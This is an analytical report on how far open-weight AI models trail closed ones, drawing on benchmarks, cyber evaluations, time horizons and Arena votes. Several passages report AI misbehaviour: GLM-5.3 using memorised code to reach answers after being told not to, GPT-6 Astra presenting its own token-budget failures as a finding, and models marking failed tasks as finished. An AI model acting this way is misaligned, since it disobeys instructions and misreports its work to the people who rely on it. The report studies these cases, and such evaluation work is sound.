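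Open-weight models may not have gained two months on closed ones between CAISI's two reports. The July suite dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and added a new cyber test. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind closed models at release, a smaller lag than GLM-5.2's.

### Three tests produce most of V4 Pro's deficit

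Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute V4 Pro's low overall score to PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles, and CAISI's table supports this. On the other six tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 four times and lost twice, by one point on GPQA Diamond and by five on SWE-Bench Verified. Those six results place V4 Pro close to where DeepSeek's own results did.

Those three tests made up half the weight in CAISI's result for V4 Pro. CAISI weights its five fields equally, and the tests within each field equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only reasoning test that V4 Pro took and the hacking puzzles were the only cyber test, so each counted for a fifth of the result. PortBench was one of two software tests, so it counted for a tenth.

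This weakens CAISI's case less than it may seem to, because every model in the table scored at least 92% on the mathematics tests and 90% on GPQA Diamond. Those tests could hardly have shown a large difference, while the three disputed tests had room for one. But the eight-month figure still depends on a judgement about how much puzzles and hacking should count relative to science and mathematics. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a different set of tests, Brand and Lambert put the lag since R1 at three to seven months.

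Two of the three results have weaknesses. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the rest statistically. For ARC-AGI-2, it averaged scores differently from the official leaderboard, although it did so for every model. The statistical method, item response theory (IRT), may also add error. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the exam data for which standard IRT was designed. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, a very small sample compared with typical exam data.

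Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI's harness, which ran each model in a simple loop with a fixed token budget, although models are trained in harnesses more like Claude Code. A simple setup can make a task look harder than it is. Their example is Bun, a software project whose developers moved it from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, while benchmarks suggest that models cannot yet do such work.

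The harness can change a comparison. In an agentic version of WeirdML, models can explore the data and test their code in a full coding harness before they submit anything. In those results, which include no open-weight models, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 points and GPT-5.5 only about 3, so GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 8.5 points to 0.4.

CAISI's lag is too long, though, only if the simple harness holds back open-weight models more than closed ones, and there is a little evidence that it does. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-Bench Verified made a difference of up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11% for GPT-5, and that weaker models are generally more sensitive to the harness. The four-point gap between those figures would make up only a quarter of V4 Pro's 16-point deficit to Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although the effect could be larger on a different test.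 Epoch AI considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, and recommends the leading products for finding the best a model can do.

Brand wrote most of this critique. His co-author, Lambert, agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand believes.

### Secret questions and a national interest

Because PortBench is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether its tasks are fair, whether its hidden checks reject correct programs, or whether its setup favours one company's models. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description. That would help outsiders check the test's design, but the questions must stay secret for it to remain a held-out test.

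CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. This rules out the simplest way to exaggerate a lag, which is to run many tests and report the ones on which the Chinese model did worst, but the set could still have favored the strengths of American models from the start. DeepSeek's choice of tests could likewise favor its own model, and it lacks the same safeguard because a developer can look at all its results before deciding which to publish.

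The tester also has an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts its report with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows a fairly steady gap between the US and China. Political leaders can influence which results come out. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do.

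Still, CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese models. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in its comparison. In 2025, it had reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance.

People outside the government have found a similar lag, which is a better reply to the objection that CAISI may be biased. Ihle's team estimated 8 to 10 months using private tests from several independent groups. This estimate and CAISI's both use ARC-AGI-2, but their methods differ, so the close match in months is partly luck. Still, bias at CAISI could not have produced the longer lags on WeirdML. A joint assessment with another country would address the objection more directly. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have since assessed Kimi K3 together,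 but only for cyber skills.

### Where the models run

Closed models normally run on servers their developers have approved, but an open-weight model can run anywhere, and a company that hosts it badly will lower its scores. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces results from Artificial Analysis, which tested gpt-oss-120B with the same weights at eleven hosts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the median score was 93.3% at eight of the hosts, 90.0% at Parasail, 83.3% at Google and 80.0% at Amazon.

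When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. Others refused requests when too many arrived at once, and Epoch AI counted these refusals as wrong answers for this experiment. In one case the setting for reasoning effort never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same score. Newer models had more of these problems than established ones, which makes the current lag harder to measure because it depends on the newest models.

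Private tests are especially exposed to this problem. The developer's own service is the natural reference for how a model should perform, but testers often avoid it to keep the developer from seeing their questions. Ihle's team, METR and Epoch AI all use outside hosts for this reason. Ihle's team warns that poor hosting may have especially lengthened the lags it measured on private tests.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on cloud servers it controlled rather than use outside hosts. It used the developers' recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

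These checks make a badly broken setup unlikely. They are weaker for PortBench, where a model must use tools over many turns, because both reproduced tests consist of separate questions and a fault might appear only in longer work. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on a test of customer-service agents differed by 23 percentage points depending on whether testers used its own programming interface or the standard one. CAISI did follow the developers' settings for preserving a model's internal reasoning, which removes one possible cause of such a fault.

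CAISI ran the open-weight models itself, which kept its PortBench questions away from DeepSeek and Z.ai. It could reach closed models only through cloud services, so it had to send the questions outside CAISI. A closed developer that could see and store them could train later models on similar tasks. There is no sign that any has. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61%, although Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 too early to benefit. The risk will grow each time CAISI reuses the questions on a new generation of closed models.

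### Contamination, targeted training or different skills

Ihle's team suspects that open-weight developers train to the test, have failed to filter all the benchmark data out of their training data, or both. Another possibility is that private tests happen to measure skills on which open-weight models are weaker. Any of these would produce a longer lag on private tests.

False reporting is not a good explanation. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. This comparison cannot detect contamination, because a model that had memorised the answers would get the same high score whoever ran the test.

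Isolating the effect of secrecy would require public and private tests of the same skill, but Ihle's study compares different skills. Most of its public tests are exams in science, mathematics or general knowledge, while the private group includes puzzles, unusual machine-learning problems, long texts and long software tasks. The lag was longest for the tests the team classed as reasoning, but all three of those are private, so either the skill being tested or the secrecy could be responsible.

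CAISI's results show that the gap depends on the skill tested, even when the questions are public. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the public hacking puzzles, nearly as much as on PortBench. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, beat Claude Opus 4 by 5 points on GPQA Diamond but lost to it by about 10 on SWE-Bench Verified. Lambert (2026) argues more generally in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap doesn't show which capabilities it covers.

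SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench come closest to a public and a private test of the same skill, since both measure programming. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, the public test, and by 19 on PortBench, the private one. Because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, it helps to compare odds as well. Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so by this comparison the wider gap in points on the private test is not a sign of benchmark-targeted training.

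The result is very different for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over GLM-5.2 was 1.4 to 1 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about 5 to 1 on the private PortBench. The results differ because Opus 4.8, the other closed model, led GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on PortBench. Anthropic may have trained harder for the public test, or GPT-5.5 may be better at translating programs. Whatever the reason, closed models can also do much worse on a private test than on a public one. The ratios are rough, because PortBench gives partial credit and its margins of error are several points wide.

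A substantial part of the longer lag on private tests is therefore explained by the different skills they measure. Benchmark-targeted training probably explains some of the rest, since developers have a strong incentive to train for the tests buyers use to compare models. Direct contamination has the least evidence. Existing data can't show how much each contributes, but a private version of a public test, with new questions of the same type and difficulty, could separate the effect of skill from the other two. If open-weight models fell further behind on the private version, preparation for the public one would be the likely cause.

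How to use the figure of 8 to 10 months depends on why the public and private results differ. If preparation for public tests causes most of the difference, the private figure is closer to the true lag and the public one is too short. If the difference arises because the tests measure different skills, both figures can be right, each for its own kind of work. Someone who needs a model for science questions could then rely on the shorter lag, while someone with an unusual programming problem should expect the longer one.

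Ihle's team thinks the lag may be longer still in everyday use, because even private benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and developers train on many such tasks. The large closed laboratories also have more business customers, and so get more feedback from real work. The team calls this speculation and cannot test it with its 17 benchmarks.

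## Results on long and realistic tasks

Real work can last for days, and the instructions often leave out much of what a newcomer would need to know. If Ihle's team is right that the lag is longer in everyday use than on benchmarks, the lag should grow as test tasks become longer and messier. Results from 2026 suggest that it does, but the evidence is limited. The best evidence is a UK government study that tests the same open-weight models on short and long tasks, but it covers only cyber skills.

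### A wider score gap without a longer lag

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a single error ruins it. A closed model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish the task 72% of the time. An open-weight model with 98% accuracy per step would finish it 52% of the time, which is 20 percentage points lower.

The lag need not grow with task length, though. If a closed model from four months ago was also 98% reliable at each step, it would finish the long task 52% of the time, and the open-weight model would be four months behind at any length. The lag grows only if the open-weight model does worse on long tasks than the older closed model it matches on short ones.

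### Short cyber tasks and a simulated network

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, allows this comparison for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The short part has 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or analysing an unfamiliar program. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight call for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

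In the long part, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and counted the steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | 70 short tasks | 32-step network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | level with Claude Opus 4.6: 4 months | as far as Claude Opus 4.5: nearly 7 months |
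| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | level with Claude Opus 4.5: 5 months | short of Claude Sonnet 4.5: about 7 months or more |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty on the short tasks, but on the network it kept pace for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although the results on its other networks were broadly similar. The step counts also don't show why a model stalled. It may have lacked the cyber skill needed for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going, and only the second would mean that the task's length was the problem.

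The lag estimates are also coarse because there are few closed models to compare with. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months apart, so GLM-5.2's lag jumps from four months to nearly seven once it falls clearly short of Opus 4.6. A modest difference in performance could therefore produce the longer lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro is stronger evidence of a longer lag, because it matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was never at the cyber frontier.

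CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 offer a partial check on whether the model is generally weak at multi-stage work. CAISI found its overall cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for each stage in developing a working attack from a known flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Measured in odds, GLM-5.2 was further behind Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench than on CAISI's hacking puzzles, but closer to GPT-5.5. If GLM-5.2 were generally weak at multi-stage work, it should have been further behind all three.

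Open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks seems to have shrunk. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found them 6 to 10 months behind, while the July study found its two models 4 to 7 months behind. Ihle's team, however, found that the lag on its mix of benchmarks grew over the same period.

### GLM-5.3: no lag, or six to seven months

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.3, whose weights were released on 28 August, was an early test of whether they would.

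According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. Those two models were less than three months old. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) summarized Z.ai's announcement as showing that Chinese models were closing in on American ones.

Epoch AI estimates a much longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Mythos Preview, also from April, scores 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171. Epoch AI warns that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. But closed models were improving so quickly in the spring that any score for GLM-5.3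 from 157 to 162 would give nearly the same lag.

Epoch AI's estimate is six to seven months partly because Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, seven weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. AISI counts the time between the two models' releases. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 would be roughly four and a half to five and a half months behind. That is close to the four months AISI estimated for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, so the two results don't show that the cyber lag grew between June and October.

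Anthropic's researchers describe a similar interval. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working attacks without human help, an ability they first announced in Mythos Preview, which appeared 4.7 months before GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted release, but this finding makes the open-weight model look strong. GLM-5.3 may still be worse at such attacks than Mythos Preview was, as the 5-point difference on Epoch AI's index suggests.

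Open-weight models compare less well with closed ones on a test with longer tasks. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 8.5 months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The lag on this test is shorter than 8.5 months if GLM-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 and matched a later closed model.

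Irregular also found a reason to distrust high scores for finding vulnerabilities. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. This sometimes gave the model an early clue, but at other times only supported a finding it had already made. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach correct answers.

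Such memory inflates a score much as contamination does, so Z.ai's figures could overstate GLM-5.3's ability if the tests use familiar code. The effect on the lag is less clear, because Irregular has seen closed models rely on such memory too.

### Long lags on short tasks

Epoch AI's furniture test shows that open-weight models can lag by months even on short tasks. Models answer questions about 60 photographs from three furniture builds. The leading score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and in September 2026 open-weight models were about seven months behind. That is about as long as GLM-5.2's lag on AISI's network, but answering a question about a photograph doesn't require a long plan, so the cause is more likely a weakness in visual and spatial reasoning. The difference in ability is also large, since seven months at the average pace of 5.2 points a month corresponds to about 36 points.

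Tests of models working as agents, which use tools over many turns, show somewhat shorter lags. Cloutier and colleagues averaged scores on four such tests, covering software engineering, web research and knowledge work. On that average, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. Six months is the better measure of the lag behind the frontier, because GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5. It is still shorter than the 8.5 months open-weight models took to catch the first reasoning models on tests made up of separate questions. The four agent tests are public, though Cloutier and colleagues chose newer ones to limit memorisation.

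The results for GLM-5.2 are the easiest to compare because many testers have measured it. It was about four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, six on the agent tests and nearly seven on the simulated network. This fits the idea that the lag grows with task length. But CAISI also put it six months behind, on a suite whose tests mostly consist of separate questions, so the choice of skills can evidently change the lag as much as task length does.

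### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each model attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50%. The curve is much like the one in item response theory, but uses human working time in place of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a task that takes a human two hours.

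If the horizon of the closed frontier doubles at a steady rate, a ratio between two horizons converts directly into a lag:

lag in months ≈ doubling time × log₂(closed horizon ÷ open horizon)

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, an open-weight model with half the frontier's horizon is four months behind, and one with a quarter of it is eight months behind. If the lag is about 4.4 months, as Mozilla estimates, the best closed models can handle tasks slightly more than twice as long as the best open-weight models can. Epoch AI's 8-point gap from May, at its rough rate of one doubling per 5 points, is 1.6 doublings, or 6.4 months.

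METR itself has measured few open-weight models. Its update log lists DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. The entries from then until May 2026 are all for closed models, so GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are missing. METR's clearest statement about the lag comes from its 2025 tests, which found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models similar to frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year. That result is now too old to be strong evidence of the current lag.

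Measuring today's open-weight models would not be enough to give a reliable ratio between their time horizons and those of the best closed models, because METR's tasks have become too easy for the closed models. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did far worse on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Tests that every model fails can't be used to measure a lag, so the hardest realistic tasks may make open-weight and closed models look more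 alike than they are.

Horizons from METR's tests also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that models do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This matters a great deal for forecasts of what AI can do, but it need not affect the lag. If messy work shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between an open-weight model and a closed one stays the same, and the lag changes only if open-weight models lose more than closed ones do.

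### Work that people would accept

There is some evidence that they do lose more. For the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

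The closed leaders did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models struggled even there. On public coding tests, by contrast, the best open-weight models come close to closed ones. But with only 11 tasks and a single attempt at each, these results could be largely due to chance.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model did 65% of the work. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Epoch AI had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If open-weight models cannot yet do that task, leaving it out makes the gap look smaller.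 Hong's November follow-up on newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of the six she tested met the employee standard.

Software offers a stricter test of usefulness because a project's maintainers decide whether to accept, or "merge", each code change. METR compared such decisions with the results of SWE-bench, which accepts any change that passes its automated tests. Many of the AI-written changes that passed would not have been merged, according to the title of the study, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or ignore a project's conventions. Automated scores therefore exaggerate how much usable code models write, but they distort the lag between open-weight and closed models only if maintainers would reject passing code from the two groups at different rates.

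On realistic software work, the gap between open and closed models is widest on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from the Californian research team TokenWave AI. *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026), a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, describes its 101 tasks from real open-source projects. Each task is set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, project boards, chats and a history of earlier changes. The model gets a short handover note and has to get the rest of the information from these colleagues.

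Of the 101 tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed eight (7.92%) and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven (6.93%). All the other models, including those from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, completed at most one. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model that could do 7% of such tasks would have less than a 1% chance of completing fewer than two out of 101.

The difficulty seems to lie in the programming itself rather than in gathering requirements from colleagues in the simulated office. Even the best models obtained only 64% of the requirements from their colleagues, but when the researchers supplied all the requirements at the start, the share of completed tasks did not change. Models were also poor judges of their own work, and 31% of the tasks they marked as finished failed the tests.

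Converting these scores into months of lag requires results for older closed models. If Claude Opus 4.6 also completed at most one task, the SWE-CoWork results would be consistent with a lag of about six months. All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial progress, so an open-weight model that nearly finished 50 tasks would get the same score as one that made no progress.

A controlled trial in which people did the same work with an open-weight model and with a closed one would give the most direct evidence about usefulness, but none of the lag estimates from 2026 rests on such a trial. The best-known trial of AI coding tools, which METR published in July 2025, compared work with AI to work without it. Experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools on projects they already knew well. That result is about early-2025 models, but it shows why trials are useful, since no benchmark score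 would have predicted it. People can catch a model's mistakes or waste time on them, so the practical difference between two models could be smaller or larger than the difference in their scores.

### Harness, token budget and cost

On long tasks, the harness can matter as much as the model. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their agent tests, but they say it didn't give users a better experience. They attribute this to Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, which was more polished at the time than OpenAI's Codex. A test that runs every model in the same simple harness measures the lag between models but leaves out differences between harnesses, which also affect the lag customers experience.

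Testers also differ in how much they adapt the harness to each model. METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes avoidable failures before the real test. AISI made no such special effort for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated their best performance. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, harness and token budget.

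The token budget limits how long a model can work on a task, so a low budget could hide the advantage of a model that makes good use of extra time. AISI checked this by running its full set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens per task. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models, so the four- and five-month lags don't depend on the smaller budget.

Equal token budgets can cost very different amounts. The table gives AISI's figures in US dollars, based on the developers' advertised prices. The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time.

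| Models compared | Network run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

These figures bear on an argument that the usual estimates of the lag are too short because they ignore efficiency. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that a model can match another's score while using more tokens or computing power, so a country or company with limited hardware could run fewer copies of it.

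AISI's data suggest that V4 Pro used about 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5 to do the same work, because it was 71 times cheaper for the same number of tokens but only 45 times cheaper per task. GLM-5.2 probably used fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, because it was 2.5 times cheaper per task but only 1.8 times cheaper per token. It also reached the seventh step of the simulated network with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. The comparisons with Opus are rough, because input and output tokens have different prices and the per-token and per-task figures come from different kinds of work. AISI also ran the open-weight models through outside hosts, so the real costs may differ.

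Low prices let users make up for some of the lag by trying again. louismegatron, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese open-weight models can match the time horizons of leading American ones if they simply run each task twice, and still cost less. If a model has a chance p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

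A model's average success rate covers tasks on which its chances differ widely, and more attempts don't help with tasks that are beyond the model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed ones half the time, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%, compared with 75% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

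Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one. That is easy when a program can check the result, as in many cyber tasks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of a major web browser for roughly $1,000 each, and an attacker can see whether an attack works. A manager choosing among ten drafts of a research plan has to read them all. Cheap repetition can therefore shorten the effective lag in cyberattacks and some kinds of programming, but it helps much less with office work, where Epoch AI found open-weight models weakest.

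## Blind votes and market share

People's choices between models are another kind of evidence, useful for work that no program can check. Two large records of these choices are votes between anonymous answers and data on which models people use in practice. The votes imply that open-weight models lag far behind the closed frontier, although the gap looks small at first. Usage also seems to put open-weight models close to the frontier, but it depends on much besides ability.

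### How votes become ratings

A preference arena is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes in blind comparisons. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the public ranking, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). By 22 November 2026, the main text ranking drew on 9.2 million votes and covered 427 models (Arena, 2026).

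Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some rankings in sports and online games. It gives each model one rating and predicts the vote from the difference between two ratings:

share of votes for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

This is the curve from item response theory, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. Two models with equal ratings should each get half the votes. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model about 64%, as Tunguz (2026) notes, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

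The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared directly. If A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C, then A is 200 points above C and should get 76% against it. Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that such predictions are reliable only if the votes are an unbiased sample and a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other.

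Arena also has to correct for voters' habits. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In those votes, people favoured the answer on the left. A model also had an advantage if it came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena keeps both biases out of the ratings by adding a term for each to the formula. Its standard text ranking corrects for the length and formatting of answers in a similar way.

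### The difference between open and closed models since 2023

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the best closed and open-weight models on Arena up to March 2026. The last row of the table uses Arena's own ratings from mid-November, and the formula gives the vote shares.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Points behind the best closed model | Expected vote for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
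| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 39 | 56% |

Stanford HAI concludes that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024. The February 2025 figure from its separate comparison of American and Chinese models suggests that open-weight models had almost caught up again. The apparent narrowing since March 2026 is small. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November, but it had only about 4,300 votes, so its margin of error was 10 points.

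The November difference also depends on how Arena classifies Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which it lists as proprietary although Meta published the weights in October. If the public weights match the version Arena tested, the model's rating of 1,493 makes it the highest-rated open-weight model, and the difference falls from 39 points to 33.

Stanford HAI's most quoted figure, a lead of 2.7%, compares the best American model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, with the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Both models are closed, so the figure doesn't measure the gap between closed and open-weight models, which the report gives as 3.4%.

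Neither percentage means much, because only differences between ratings matter, as on the ECI scale. The 49 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 are 3.4% of GLM-5's rating of 1,454, but they would be 11% if Arena had set every rating 1,000 points lower.

### Why a small difference can hide a large one

Many requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, and votes on those requests are weak evidence of which model is more capable. Suppose voters split evenly on 80% of requests but prefer the closed model 80% of the time on the rest. The closed model would get 56% of all votes, the same share as in November, but its lead on the harder 20% of requests would be about 240 points.

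Really hard requests are rarer than that. In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level requests, which made up 5.5% of the total. Arena found that these requests separate models more sharply, but a model that won every one of them and split the other votes evenly would lead the main ranking by just 19 points.

Open-weight models can also trail by more on code than on chat. In March 2026, CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* put GLM-5 7% behind Claude Opus 4.6 in Arena's code ranking, about twice its deficit on text. CodeSOTA still describes code as the area where open-weight models excel. By July, however, Kimi K3 had entered Arena's front-end code ranking in first place, so open-weight models can overcome a deficit on code.

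Voters also reward things other than ability, and may prefer a long, well-organised answer to a short one that is equally correct. Arena's correction for style doesn't seem to explain why the difference is small, since it was 33 points in the uncorrected ratings from around September. But the correction covers only features that a program can count, so a friendly or confident tone may still win votes.

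Voters often can't check the answer to a hard question. Someone who asks for a proof or a diagnosis may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and will then vote on clarity or confidence. Web pages are easier to judge because the voter can try them, but a page that works can still have code that is hard to maintain.

Arena's ratings can reflect little of a developer's progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Raschka's combined benchmark ranking, had a rating of 1,502 on 22 November, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had 1,503. Anthropic made large gains on difficult tests over those nine months, but Arena's voters did not prefer the newer model.

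### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

In April 2025, a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick that people could not download entered Arena's ranking in second place. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 votes involving the tested model and added the downloadable version to the ranking. In November 2026, the downloadable version was 260th, behind Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before Llama 4.

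Singh and colleagues analysed data from two million votes and found that Meta had also tested 27 anonymous models on Arena before Llama 4's release. Arena let developers test several versions and publish only the score of the one they released. Because chance affects every score, the best of many scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

Singh and colleagues tested how much this could matter by submitting two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena replied that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error, which were about 20 points. That is true, but a developer that keeps the higher of two scores still benefits from random variation.

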